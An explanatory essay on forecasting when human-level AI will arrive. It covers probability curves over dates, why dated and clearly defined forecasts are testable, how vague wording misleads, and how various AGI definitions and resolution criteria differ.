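# Forecasting when machines will reach human-level intelligence, and why forecasts need dates

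## What a forecast of human-level AI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive work, but definitions differ, and forecast dates change with the definition. Researchers have predicted such machines since the 1950s. A forecast of when they will arrive is called a timeline. Timelines now come from expert surveys, forecasting tournaments, mathematical models and interviews with company heads, and governments and firms use them to decide how soon to prepare.

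Most people state a timeline as a single year. An uncertain forecaster, however, gives some probability to each of many years. A single year is one point in that distribution, and people seldom say whether it is the median, the most likely year or something else.

### A probability for every date

The fullest way to state a timeline is to give, for each date, the probability that human-level AI will have arrived by then. These probabilities are cumulative, so the figure for 2030 includes the chance of arrival in any earlier year. They can rise or stay level from one date to the next, but they can never fall. They need not reach 100%, since human-level AI may never arrive.

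Here is an invented curve, as a forecaster might draw it at the start of 2027.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 7% | 10% |
| 2029 | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 12% | 32% |
| 2031 | 10% | 42% |
| 2032 | 8% | 50% |
| 2033–2040 | 28% | 78% |
| 2041–2050 | 12% | 90% |
| 2051–2100 | 6% | 96% |
| Later, or never | 4% | – |

The 10% date is the end of 2028, where the right-hand column reaches 10%. The column reaches 50% at the end of 2032. This is the median date, by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to have arrived as not. It reaches 90% at the end of 2050. The period between the 10% and 90% dates is the 80% interval, and the forecaster gives a one-in-five chance that the event falls outside it. The 10% date is four years before the median, while the 90% date is eighteen years after it. This asymmetry is natural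 because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today, but there is no fixed limit on how late it can arrive.

The middle column shows the mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, which is 2030. But the forecaster gives only a 32% chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of that year.

Sometimes the useful number is a conditional forecast, which gives a probability assuming that something else is true. If 2032 ends without AGI, what remains is the 50% the forecaster put on AGI arriving later or never. Of those 50 points, 28 lie between 2033 and 2040, so the chance of arrival by 2040 becomes 28/50, or 56%. The new median is the date by which half of the remaining points, or 25, have been added to the original 50%. The curve reaches that 75% in the late 2030s, so the median moves about seven years later, even though the forecaster has changed no opinions and learned only that AGI has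 not arrived yet. A forecast date that moves later is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the forecaster's reasoning was bad.

Older work by the researcher Tom Davidson, which Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, has this form. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, given that none existed when he wrote. The condition can also be a policy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that an official who is given only a 20% chance of some event can't tell whether any particular action would change it. They want forecasters to estimate how different investment or diplomatic choices would change the dates.

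The quality of such a curve depends partly on the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and events given a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten. Calibration can't be judged from a single curve for one event. If AGI arrives in 2028, that won't refute the forecaster in the table, who gave it a 10% chance of arriving by then, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Judging calibration takes a long record, and Sarma and colleagues point out that existing records cover other questions, mostly short-term and well specified. Skill at those questions may or may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

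### What "AGI by 2030" may mean

Three people can say "AGI by 2030" and mean different things, without any of them promising it. The first, who drew the table above, means that 2030 is the most likely single year, with a 32% chance of AGI by the end of that year. The second means that 2030 is the median, so the chance is 50%. The third means that the chance is 10%, which is too high to rule out.

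These readings also differ widely in real forecasts. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines the probability curve that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee known for early dates, gave in early 2026 for when AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard all this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive. He thinks that conclusion understates what the curve shows but is still better than "four years". Most people, he says, treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

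In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors published a story in which AI surpasses people in 2027. That year was roughly their mode, and their medians were later. When they released new estimates, several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, compared the old mode with a new figure based on medians and reported a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that these are two different statistics. Kokotajlo's own median did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but counting from 2027 overstates the delay.

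Ordinary wording also makes forecasts less precise. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to come in 2026–2027. A month later Amodei's phrase was "possibly by 2026 or 2027", with "almost certainly no later than 2030" in brackets. The same two years had moved from the middle of his probability curve to its early end. The later wording is better because it gives two points on the curve, even if in words. By contrast, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now thinks that AGI "could arrive" by 2028, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, which a person could sincerely say whether they put the chance at 5% or 60%.

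Describing a probability curve in conversation is an open problem, and Ord admits he has no settled answer. Two suggestions in the online discussion of *Broad Timelines* would each have prevented the newspapers' error. Ord offers a sentence with two dates, one before which leading forecasters cannot rule out the event and one by which they think it will probably have happened. Another commenter suggests giving the 25%, 50% and 75% dates, because American universities report applicants' test scores in much the same way and families understand them.

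### Forecasts, targets and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. When Wiblin interviewed Ord in August 2026, Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that at least doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours. He added that he could not rule out its arriving within nine months. This forecast includes an event, a date and a probability, so people can disagree with it.

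A target is a date by which someone intends to do something. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a system that Fortune (2026) describes as able to set its own research questions. That date was a plan, though The Information called it a "very specific prediction" when OpenAI first announced it in autumn 2025. A target is still informative, because the company controls the budget and knows its unreleased systems. OpenAI also says it met an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" by September 2026, though by its own measurements. But a target doesn't include the chance of missing it. Managers may pick a date they expect to beat or one they think they have an even chance of meeting, and outsiders can't tell which they chose.

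Forecasts can also turn into targets. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then planned around the trend, and firms worked to stay on it for fear of falling behind.

A scenario is a connected account of what might happen. The best-known current one is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the story behind the newspaper reports. It follows AI companies and governments through the arrival of superhuman AI and branches into two endings. *AI 2027* describes itself as one of many possible futures, but it also aims for predictive accuracy, which makes it close to a forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains how the two differ in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). On the main points, the team tried to write what they thought most likely, but they then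 had to fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely.

A story with many details is improbable even if each detail is likely. Ten independent details, each 80% likely, have only about an 11% chance of all coming true. A step-by-step story also tends to run early, because its writers have no good place to include delays they can't identify in advance. One participant in the discussion of Ord's essay compares it with planning a project whose listed steps add up to four months, but for which the sensible estimate is six because something will go wrong and nobody knows what.

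Planners can use a scenario without settling how probable it is. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence ministries prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Treating the year in such a plan as the planners' median estimate would be a misuse of the plan.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

So far this section has assumed that forecasts are about the same event, but forecasters often use the same words for very different events. The summary of *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists this as a common error. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that people treat as one.

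- **A capability first exists.** Some system, probably inside the company that built it, can do the thing. Outsiders may not know, and even insiders may find it hard to establish by testing.
- **The capability is in wide use.** Firms and individuals have it in their ordinary products and working routines, but the broad effects on society have yet to appear.
- **The economy and society change.** Effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

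A forecast of when AI will reach human level and a later forecast of when it will affect the economy can both be right. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045. Suppose a laboratory finishes a system in 2030 that can do most office work as well as the staff. For a year or two the laboratory uses it only in-house, because of its cost or because regulators object. Then an insurance company buys access. It has to decide who is responsible for the system's errors, rewrite its procedures and connect old databases. It does this one department at a time, while its competitors do the same at their own speed. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve: firms pay for the reorganisation first, and the gains appear in national statistics much later. Both forecasts would be right if those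 statistics first showed a large change in 2045.

A lag of fifteen years would not be strange, since American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI might spread faster because software needs no new wiring. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but trying a product involves much less than reorganising a firm around it. A sufficiently capable system might also help to solve the problems that hold up its own adoption. That possibility is harder to dismiss, because nobody has observed such a system. The two predictions are therefore compatible, but anyone who holds both must also believe that very capable AI will meet ordinary delays.

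Computer scientists mostly forecast the first of the three events and economists the last, which explains part of their disagreement. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who look at the same data and use the same definition still come to very different dates. Which event matters depends on the decision. A dangerous capability can do harm before anyone sells it, so security measures have to be based on the first event, whereas policy on jobs and schooling can be based more on what happens in the economy.

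### Who makes the forecasts

No group is expert in predicting when AGI will arrive. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several groups, each with its own kind of knowledge.

AI researchers understand the technology, and a survey of thousands of published authors is less dominated by enthusiasts than a poll of one company. But a specialist in one kind of algorithm has no particular training in judging trends across the field. Researchers have also given much later dates when surveys asked about automating all occupations than when they asked about all tasks, which suggests that many respondents had not thought the matter through.

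Trained forecasters have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Superforecasters, who are selected for their exceptional records in scored forecasting tournaments, are practised at turning scattered evidence into probabilities, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or so, but many know little about AI. Forecasters who follow AI closely, such as the team Samotsvety or many contributors to the prediction website Metaculus, may have become interested in it because they already had high expectations for it.

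The heads of AI companies see the next generation of systems before anyone else does. But they also need investors, and people who doubted that AGI was near would seldom have ended up in the job. They sometimes have non-commercial motives too. Hassabis has acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to get governments and the public to take the subject seriously.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, uses a model to forecast, among other things, the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original model was based on measurements of the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete, and that the group regularly revises its forecasts as evidence comes in. Modelling makes assumptions explicit,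 so others can challenge them. Few outsiders have done so systematically, according to Sarma and colleagues, and small changes in uncertain inputs can move the forecast by years or decades.

The public has the least access to the AI laboratories. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. The public and the superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. The comparison covered a short period and concerned capabilities. The public may know more about deployment and its consequences than about the technology, since labour opposition and popular backlash could slow adoption, and engineers have no special insight into how voters and employees will react.

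## Why a forecast without a date is hard to test or act on

Suppose someone says that machines will one day think. A single thinking machine would prove the claim right, but waiting can never prove it wrong, because if no machine thinks by 2100, one still might in 2101. The claim is compatible with everything that has happened in computing since the 1950s, but it would also be compatible with a history in which computers stopped improving in 1970.

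Someone who says only that AGI will arrive "one day" may be right, but nobody can learn from that claim how far to trust them. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2035, and a rival gives 20%. If 2035 ends without AGI, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a 10% chance and the rival 80%. Anyone who had found the two equally credible should then favour the rival by eight to one. The person who said "one day" cannot be included in this comparison, because they gave no probability that 2035 would end without AGI.

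### Forecasts that nobody can mark wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent twenty years comparing experts' predictions with what later happened. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and the journalist Dan Gardner describe predictions that seem plainly wrong but are hard to score. In 2007, for example, Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get "any significant market share". According to the book's figures, as reported by Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, the iPhone had 42% of the American smartphone market but only 6% of the world market for all mobile phones. The first figure makes Ballmer look foolish, but he hadn't said which market he meant, what share would be significant, or by when.

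Ballmer admitted in 2009 that he had seriously underestimated the iPhone, as Shortform also notes, and his own verdict is good evidence of what he meant. But the wording of his forecast didn't force him to admit it, and other forecasters in his position have not conceded.

In November 2010, 23 economists, investors and writers, including Asness and Boskin, published an open letter to Ben Bernanke, chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The Fed was buying bonds on a very large scale to bring interest rates down. The signatories wanted it to stop because they thought the purchases would "risk currency debasement and inflation". They didn't say how much inflation, how soon or how likely. Four years later inflation was still low, and Bloomberg News interviewed nine of them for *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014). Everyone who commented stood by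 the letter. The investment writer James Grant said there was plenty of inflation on Wall Street, though none at the checkout. The historian Niall Ferguson pointed to the word "risk" and asked readers to "note the absence of a date". Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, remarked that clever forecasters "never give a number and a date", then said he expected core inflation to pass 2% but didn't know when.

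According to *Just How Infamous Was that Infamous Open Letter to Bernanke?* (2014), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, the signatories kept saying in their defence that they had warned only of a risk and that the risk was still there. Anyone can use those defences in any year, whatever prices do. American inflation surged in 2021 and 2022, after a pandemic and more bond purchases, but we can't tell from the letter's wording whether that vindicates a warning made in 2010.

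The signatories were arguing about a policy, and a warning can be reasonable even if the harm never comes, just as buying home insurance is reasonable even if the house never burns down. But they could have given a warning that others could check, such as a 30% chance that prices would rise by more than 4% in some year before 2015. The public would then have known how worried to be, and could have compared this forecast with those of economists who put the chance at 3%.

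Some professional forecasters may leave out dates simply because they assume their listeners know what timescale they have in mind, a habit mentioned in SuperSummary's *Superforecasting*, a study guide to the book. Others may do it to protect themselves. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that well-known commentators have mastered "the art of appearing to go out on a limb". Events often surprise them, so vagueness protects their reputations and is a sensible career choice. His forecasting tournaments prevent this vagueness by requiring entrants to give a probability for a defined outcome within a defined period.

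People misjudge dated forecasts too. When an online prediction market gave a 75% chance that the Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare, and the court upheld it, a *New York Times* journalist declared the forecast wrong. In the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner object that the market had left a 25% chance of this result. One outcome can shift the odds between two forecasters, as in the eight-to-one case, but judging either one takes a scoring rule, described in a later section, and a long record, which only dated forecasts can build.

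A date alone doesn't make a forecast testable. A researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy tried to score old long-range forecasts for accuracy and gave up on many of them. One, from 1964, was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It still can't be judged right or wrong, because by 2000 computers could beat the best human chess players, which many people would once have taken as proof of a high IQ, but couldn't hold a conversation. The researcher also found that the people who ran or funded even the most prominent long-range studies had apparently never checked the forecasts. A date tells everyone when to check a forecast, but to know what to look for they also need a definition of the event, the subject of the next section.

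### What people hear in "could" and "possible"

Some forecasts give an event and a date but state the probability only in words. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which surprised the official, who had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by the phrase in their own report. According to Tetlock and Gardner in the Wall Street Journal, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

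In 1961, President Kennedy's military advisers told him that a CIA plan to overthrow Fidel Castro had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words reportedly said afterwards that he had meant about 25%. Kennedy apparently took them as encouragement and approved the landing at the Bay of Pigs, which failed. Nobody knows whether a number would have changed his mind. When participants in a recent forecasting workshop were asked to translate "fair chance" into a number, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, more than twice what the adviser had meant.

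Larger surveys show the same spread. In *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, Mauboussin and Mauboussin (2018) followed up an older test of about two dozen NATO officers, who had agreed on some words and differed widely on others. They asked 1,700 members of the public to assign probabilities to 23 words and phrases, shown in random order. Most readings of "real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%. "Possible" and its variants were especially confusing, and not everyone took even "always" to mean 100%.

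The slides for Tetlock's *How Much Better Can We Get* (2016) list similar probability ranges: 22% to 89% for "a real possibility", 9% to 64% for something that "might happen", and 2% to 56% for something that "could happen". The last range applies to Hassabis's statement that AGI "could arrive" by 2028.

Kent proposed a chart tying each phrase to a range of numbers, but his agency ignored it for decades. In 2015, Tetlock and Gardner reported that American intelligence analysts had begun to use numbers.

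### What the dates change for a planner

An undated forecast is also of little use to anyone deciding what to do. Suppose a government can pay 10 units for a four-year programme to prepare the country for AGI. If AGI arrives between the end of year 4 and the end of year 10, the programme has a 50% chance of averting a loss of 100 units. If AGI arrives sooner, the programme isn't ready. If it arrives later, assume for now that the preparations are out of date and do no good.

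The programme's expected benefit is the loss (100), times the chance that the programme averts it (0.5), times the probability P that AGI arrives in years 4–10, which comes to 50 × P. P is the cumulative probability of arrival by year 10 minus the cumulative probability by year 4. The programme is worth its cost of 10 if P is above 20%.

Three advisers, Anna, Ben and Clara, give the government these forecasts.

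| Adviser | Chance by year 4 | Chance by year 10 | Chance in years 4–10 | Expected benefit | After the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 80% | 40% | 20 | +10 |
| Ben | 2% | 10% | 8% | 4 | –6 |
| Clara | 90% | 97% | 7% | 3.5 | –6.5 |

The government should fund the programme if it accepts Anna's forecast, but not if it accepts Ben's. Clara's forecast also counts against funding it, even though she is the most alarmed of the three, because she expects AGI to arrive before the work is finished. Suppose there is a faster programme that takes one year and also costs 10, but has only a 25% chance of averting the loss if AGI arrives between years 1 and 10. If Clara gives a 30% chance of AGI within the first year, the chance that it arrives in that later period is 67%. The expected benefit is then about 17, so on her forecast this cruder programme is a better purchase than the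 original.

All three advisers could sincerely tell the minister that AGI will come. That wouldn't help the minister decide whether to sign, because it is consistent with one forecast under which the programme doubles its money and two under which it loses more than half. Replacing "will" with a weaker word doesn't help. If an adviser says that AGI "could" arrive in years 4–10, the minister might take that to mean any probability in Tetlock's range of 2% to 56%, which puts the expected benefit anywhere between 1 and 28.

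The result depends on the assumption that the preparations go out of date. Suppose instead that they last for ever, and that Ben gives a 90% chance that AGI arrives eventually. The chance that it arrives after year 4 is now 88%, so the expected benefit is 44 and Ben too should favour the programme, but he has no reason to hurry. If the government starts six years later, it loses protection only against the 8% chance of arrival in years 4–10, which lowers the expected benefit by 4, and it can use those six years to find out what sort of AI it is preparing for. For long-lasting preparations, the dates therefore matter more for deciding when the government should act than for deciding whether it should.

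A single date would not have been enough for the minister either, because advisers who agree on the date can still have good reason to disagree about the spending. Imagine two more advisers who both name year 7 as their median. One is confident, with 5% by year 4 and 95% by year 10, so 90% falls in the useful period and the programme is worth 45. The other is very unsure, with 41% by year 4 and 59% by year 10, so only 18% falls in the useful period and the programme is worth 9, just less than it costs.

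The 50% chance of success and the loss of 100 are also guesses, and an error in either could outweigh any disagreement over dates. Sarma and colleagues also note that two officials can accept the same forecast and still choose differently, because they have different aims, options and attitudes to risk. A probability for each date therefore isn't enough to make the decision, but without one the minister can't judge whether the programme would be finished in time.

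Funders of machine-intelligence research have made a similar argument about plans. In the 1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran a large machine-intelligence programme called Strategic Computing. Its intended products included a self-driving vehicle and a robotic assistant for pilots. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a history of these projects, explains that it was not enough to say a robotic assistant would be possible some day, since "there has to be a target date", with milestones before it to show whether the work was on course. A target is not a forecast, but the objection to leaving out the date is the same. An undated plan can never be late, so its funders never reach a day when they ought to stop paying, and in that sense a plan for an intelligent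 machine remains speculation until it has a date, however much work goes into it.

### Objections to demanding dates

Some claims about thinking machines are about what is possible, rather than forecasts or plans. Human brains are physical objects and they think, so some arrangements of matter can think, and unless biology has an ingredient that engineers can't reproduce, a machine could think too. This argument may be wrong, but it doesn't need a single date or a probability over time, because it concerns only what can exist. It refutes the view that the chance of AGI is zero in every future year. A planner learns little more from it, since Anna, Ben and Clara can all accept it and still disagree about the next ten years.

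A more common complaint is that dates are falsely precise. Sarma and colleagues decline to offer a definitive timeline because they think it would mislead, given what anyone knows. The record supports them. Tetlock and Gardner report that in Tetlock's study, experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell as they forecast further ahead, and came close to guessing at three to five years. The researcher at Open Philanthropy found the decline smaller than its reputation suggests. On AI, Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from older predictions that had already failed. This would have been much harder to discover if the predictions had not included dates.

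This objection holds against a single date, because a forecaster who says only "2034" claims knowledge that nobody has. It is much weaker against a probability curve, which an unsure forecaster can make wide. The probabilities can also look too exact, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Original Biopolitics and Bionews post* (2016), a set of notes on *Superforecasting*, reports that in Tetlock's later tournaments, forecasters who distinguished between 20%, 21% and 22% were more accurate than those who worked in steps of five or ten points, and that the best forecasters lost their advantage when researchers rounded their numbers. So fine distinctions can carry information. But most of those questions covered the next one to six months, and forecasters soon learned the answers. Nobody has shown that the difference between 43% and 44% means anything in a forecast of AGI by 2034.

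Planners seldom need that much precision. Suppose an adviser can say only that the chance of arrival in years 4–10 is between 25% and 60%. The expected benefit is then between 12.5 and 30, which is always more than the cost, so the minister knows enough to act. If the adviser's range is 10% to 50%, the expected benefit is between 5 and 25, which could be more or less than the cost, and the minister doesn't know what to do. But the minister has learned that the decision depends on this one uncertainty, and that it may be worth paying to reduce it.

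Researchers object that nobody can schedule basic research. An engineer can say when a bridge will open because people have built bridges before. If AGI depends on an idea that no one has had, nobody can list the remaining tasks and add up the time they will take. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may still lack agreed standards for what counts as evidence, and that its disputes may have to wait for a conceptual breakthrough that changes the question. If they are right, an order to deliver AGI by a certain year is only a wish. Administrators can still ask for something short of a delivery date. DARPA, which prides itself on taking big risks, requires anyone who proposes a programme to answer the eight questions of the *Heilmeier Catechism*, which cover the programme's context, its costs and the effort it will take.

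A forecaster can estimate how likely an event is to happen by any given date without knowing which year it will happen. Before 2011, as Tetlock and Gardner observe, anyone who knew Tunisia could have called it a powder keg, and the description would have been just as accurate in any year for decades. Nobody could have known that a street vendor's protest in December 2010 would bring down the government. But an expert could have estimated the chance of revolution in any given year at, say, 3%. A forecaster can do the same for a breakthrough. If its chance is 3% in each year that it hasn't yet happened, the chance that it has happened within n years is 1 – 0.97ⁿ, which is 26% after ten years and passes 50% in the twenty-third.

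In the invented case, a 3% yearly chance of AGI puts about 15% on years 4–10, which makes the programme worth 7.4. At 5% a year it is worth 10.8. The decision therefore depends on a difference of two percentage points in a number that no one knows how to measure, and a forecaster may reasonably refuse to choose between the two rates. The difficulty of scheduling research is thus a good reason not to give a delivery date, but a forecaster can still give a probability over time unless they know so little that even a range of yearly chances would be arbitrary. Few people who work on AI know that little, since most would reject both a 90% chance and a one-in-a-million chance of AGI next year.

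The strongest practical objection to requiring a date is that some preparation is worthwhile whatever the date. Sarma and colleagues list examples for governments, including technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what those systems can do, and forums where countries can coordinate. Suppose a programme costs 10 and brings benefits of 12 from the AI systems that already exist. It is worth funding even if AGI never arrives, so a minister deciding on it needs neither a date nor a probability, and waiting for a forecast would waste time. Officials can also tie a response to an observable event instead of a date, as a later section explains.

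It is harder to say how many decisions are like this. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time to be useful, so "whatever the date" does not hold for the earliest dates. They also warn that people can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe, when the money might do more good elsewhere. And a minister rarely considers one programme alone. With only 10 to spend, the minister must choose between a programme that is certain to return 12 and one that returns 20 on Anna's forecast and 4 on Ben's, and so has to decide whose probabilities to believe.

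## Defining the event to be dated

Resolution criteria are the written rules that determine whether a forecast event has happened and who decides. If the criteria are good, two strangers can read them, check the public record and reach the same answer. Good criteria are harder to write for AGI than for an election, because people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

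### "AGI 2027"

Each autumn the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm, Air Street Capital, publish the State of AI Report, a long survey of the field with predictions for the next twelve months. The October 2026 edition has nine. The last one in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is, in full, "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI and no probability.

The omission is odd because Benaich's State of AI Report (2026), in its account of its own accuracy, promises that every prediction has "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". Some of the other eight predictions come close, such as the one that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. "AGI 2027" has at most a deadline, and even that is unclear. The predictions cover the twelve months to October 2027, but most readers would take "2027" to run until 31 December, so a system that appeared in November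 would meet only the later deadline.

Readers have already supplied their own definitions of the event. A Hong Kong column, etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, reported a very confident prediction that AI would surpass the broad level of human intelligence in 2027. The prediction itself doesn't mention human intelligence.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, wonders what anyone will grade the "AGI 2027" prediction against. Benaich's team grade their own predictions as hits, partials or misses, where a partial had the right direction but failed a specific condition. "AGI 2027" has no such conditions, so if AI systems in autumn 2027 are much better than today's but still make strange mistakes, the team could defend any of the three grades. They had the same problem with their 2018 prediction that deep learning would keep dominating the discussion "without major alternatives appearing".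 A year later they graded it a partial, commenting, "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this."

### Six definitions

OpenAI's charter, as Sarma and colleagues summarise it, counts a system as AGI if it performs "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. They note that this leaves open which tasks count and what "most" means. For example, a system that could do all desk work but no manual work might or might not qualify, depending on whether work is measured in tasks, hours or wages.

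The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, used a much tighter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

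The prediction website Metaculus defines AGI by a list of tests. Its older question dates from January 2020 and first asked about "the first Artificial General Intelligence system". It now has the humbler title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, by Anthony (2020). An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, gives the criteria in full. A single system must be able to:

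- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with people and machines and try to tell them apart, of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
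- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Seven months later Metaculus opened a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The play-money prediction market in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria. This system must be able to:

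- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions when it has a suitable robot body;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects, compiled by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and others;
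- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a set called APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

Both questions require the system to be "unified" enough to explain, for instance, how it answered an exam question. This excludes a bundle of separate programs, each built for one test.

Two research groups have tried to measure general intelligence directly. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), compare AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception, using tests that psychologists developed for people. According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of performance levels in *Levels of AGI* (2024). A system at the "competent" level matches at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks.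 Higher levels require the 90th percentile, then the 99th, then better performance than anyone. A separate scale describes how independently people let the system work.

| Definition | Tasks | Human standard | Cost limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Human level | None | Nobody named |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human labour | Majority of its panel |
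| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests | Easy for a typical graduate | None | Developers' demonstration or statement; a vote of three if disputed |
| Metaculus, general AI | Four harder tests, one of them physical | Possible for some people | None | Developers' demonstration or statement, or a vote of three |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten areas of cognition | Well-educated adult | None | Test scores |
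| Google DeepMind's levels | Wide range of non-physical tasks | From the median skilled adult upwards | None | Nobody named |

Only the Metaculus questions and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey collect predicted dates. The other definitions come with no forecast. The ten-area score is a weak basis for making one, because it doesn't indicate how long the remaining deficits will take to fix, and Sarma and colleagues report that these include critical deficits in long-term memory. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and would reach 100% in early 2029 if it kept rising at that rate.

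### Compared with whom, and at what cost

Definitions of "human level" compare machines with very different humans. A well-educated adult knows one or two professions, but the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to surpass strong performers in all mainly non-physical professions at once, which no human has ever done. A system that outperformed nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer but was a mediocre psychotherapist would not meet this definition, though it might well meet OpenAI's.

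The Institute also uses professionals' performance in 2025 as the standard. Otherwise, the standard would rise as professionals began to work with better AI, and machines would have to outperform people using those same machines.

Summaries can easily omit such details. Lee summarizes the definition as requiring AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost. This omits the phrase "every occupation", so under this summary AI could fail completely at a few jobs and still qualify. A footnote in the Institute's own article describes the event as AI outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which sets a higher standard for each task and no cost limit. A panellist who considered only the footnote could reasonably give a different date.

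A cost limit matters because a demonstration can be very expensive. If a company spends $50,000 on computing to write a report that an analyst would write for $500, it has shown that a machine can do the work, but nobody will replace the analyst. The Institute's limit for that report would be $2,500. This is still more than the analyst charges, so AGI as the Institute defines it could arrive before employers had any financial reason to use it. The AI Impacts surveys define high-level machine intelligence as doing the work more cheaply than people, which could happen later.

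### How reliably, and who says so

Metaculus requires its general AI system to pass the two-hour Turing test "reliably", but accepts "a single demonstration", which is a much weaker standard. If a system fools the judges in one attempt out of five, its developers have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one success in ten independent trials, and they can publish only that success. To prevent this, the criteria would have to fix the number of trials in advance and count all of them.

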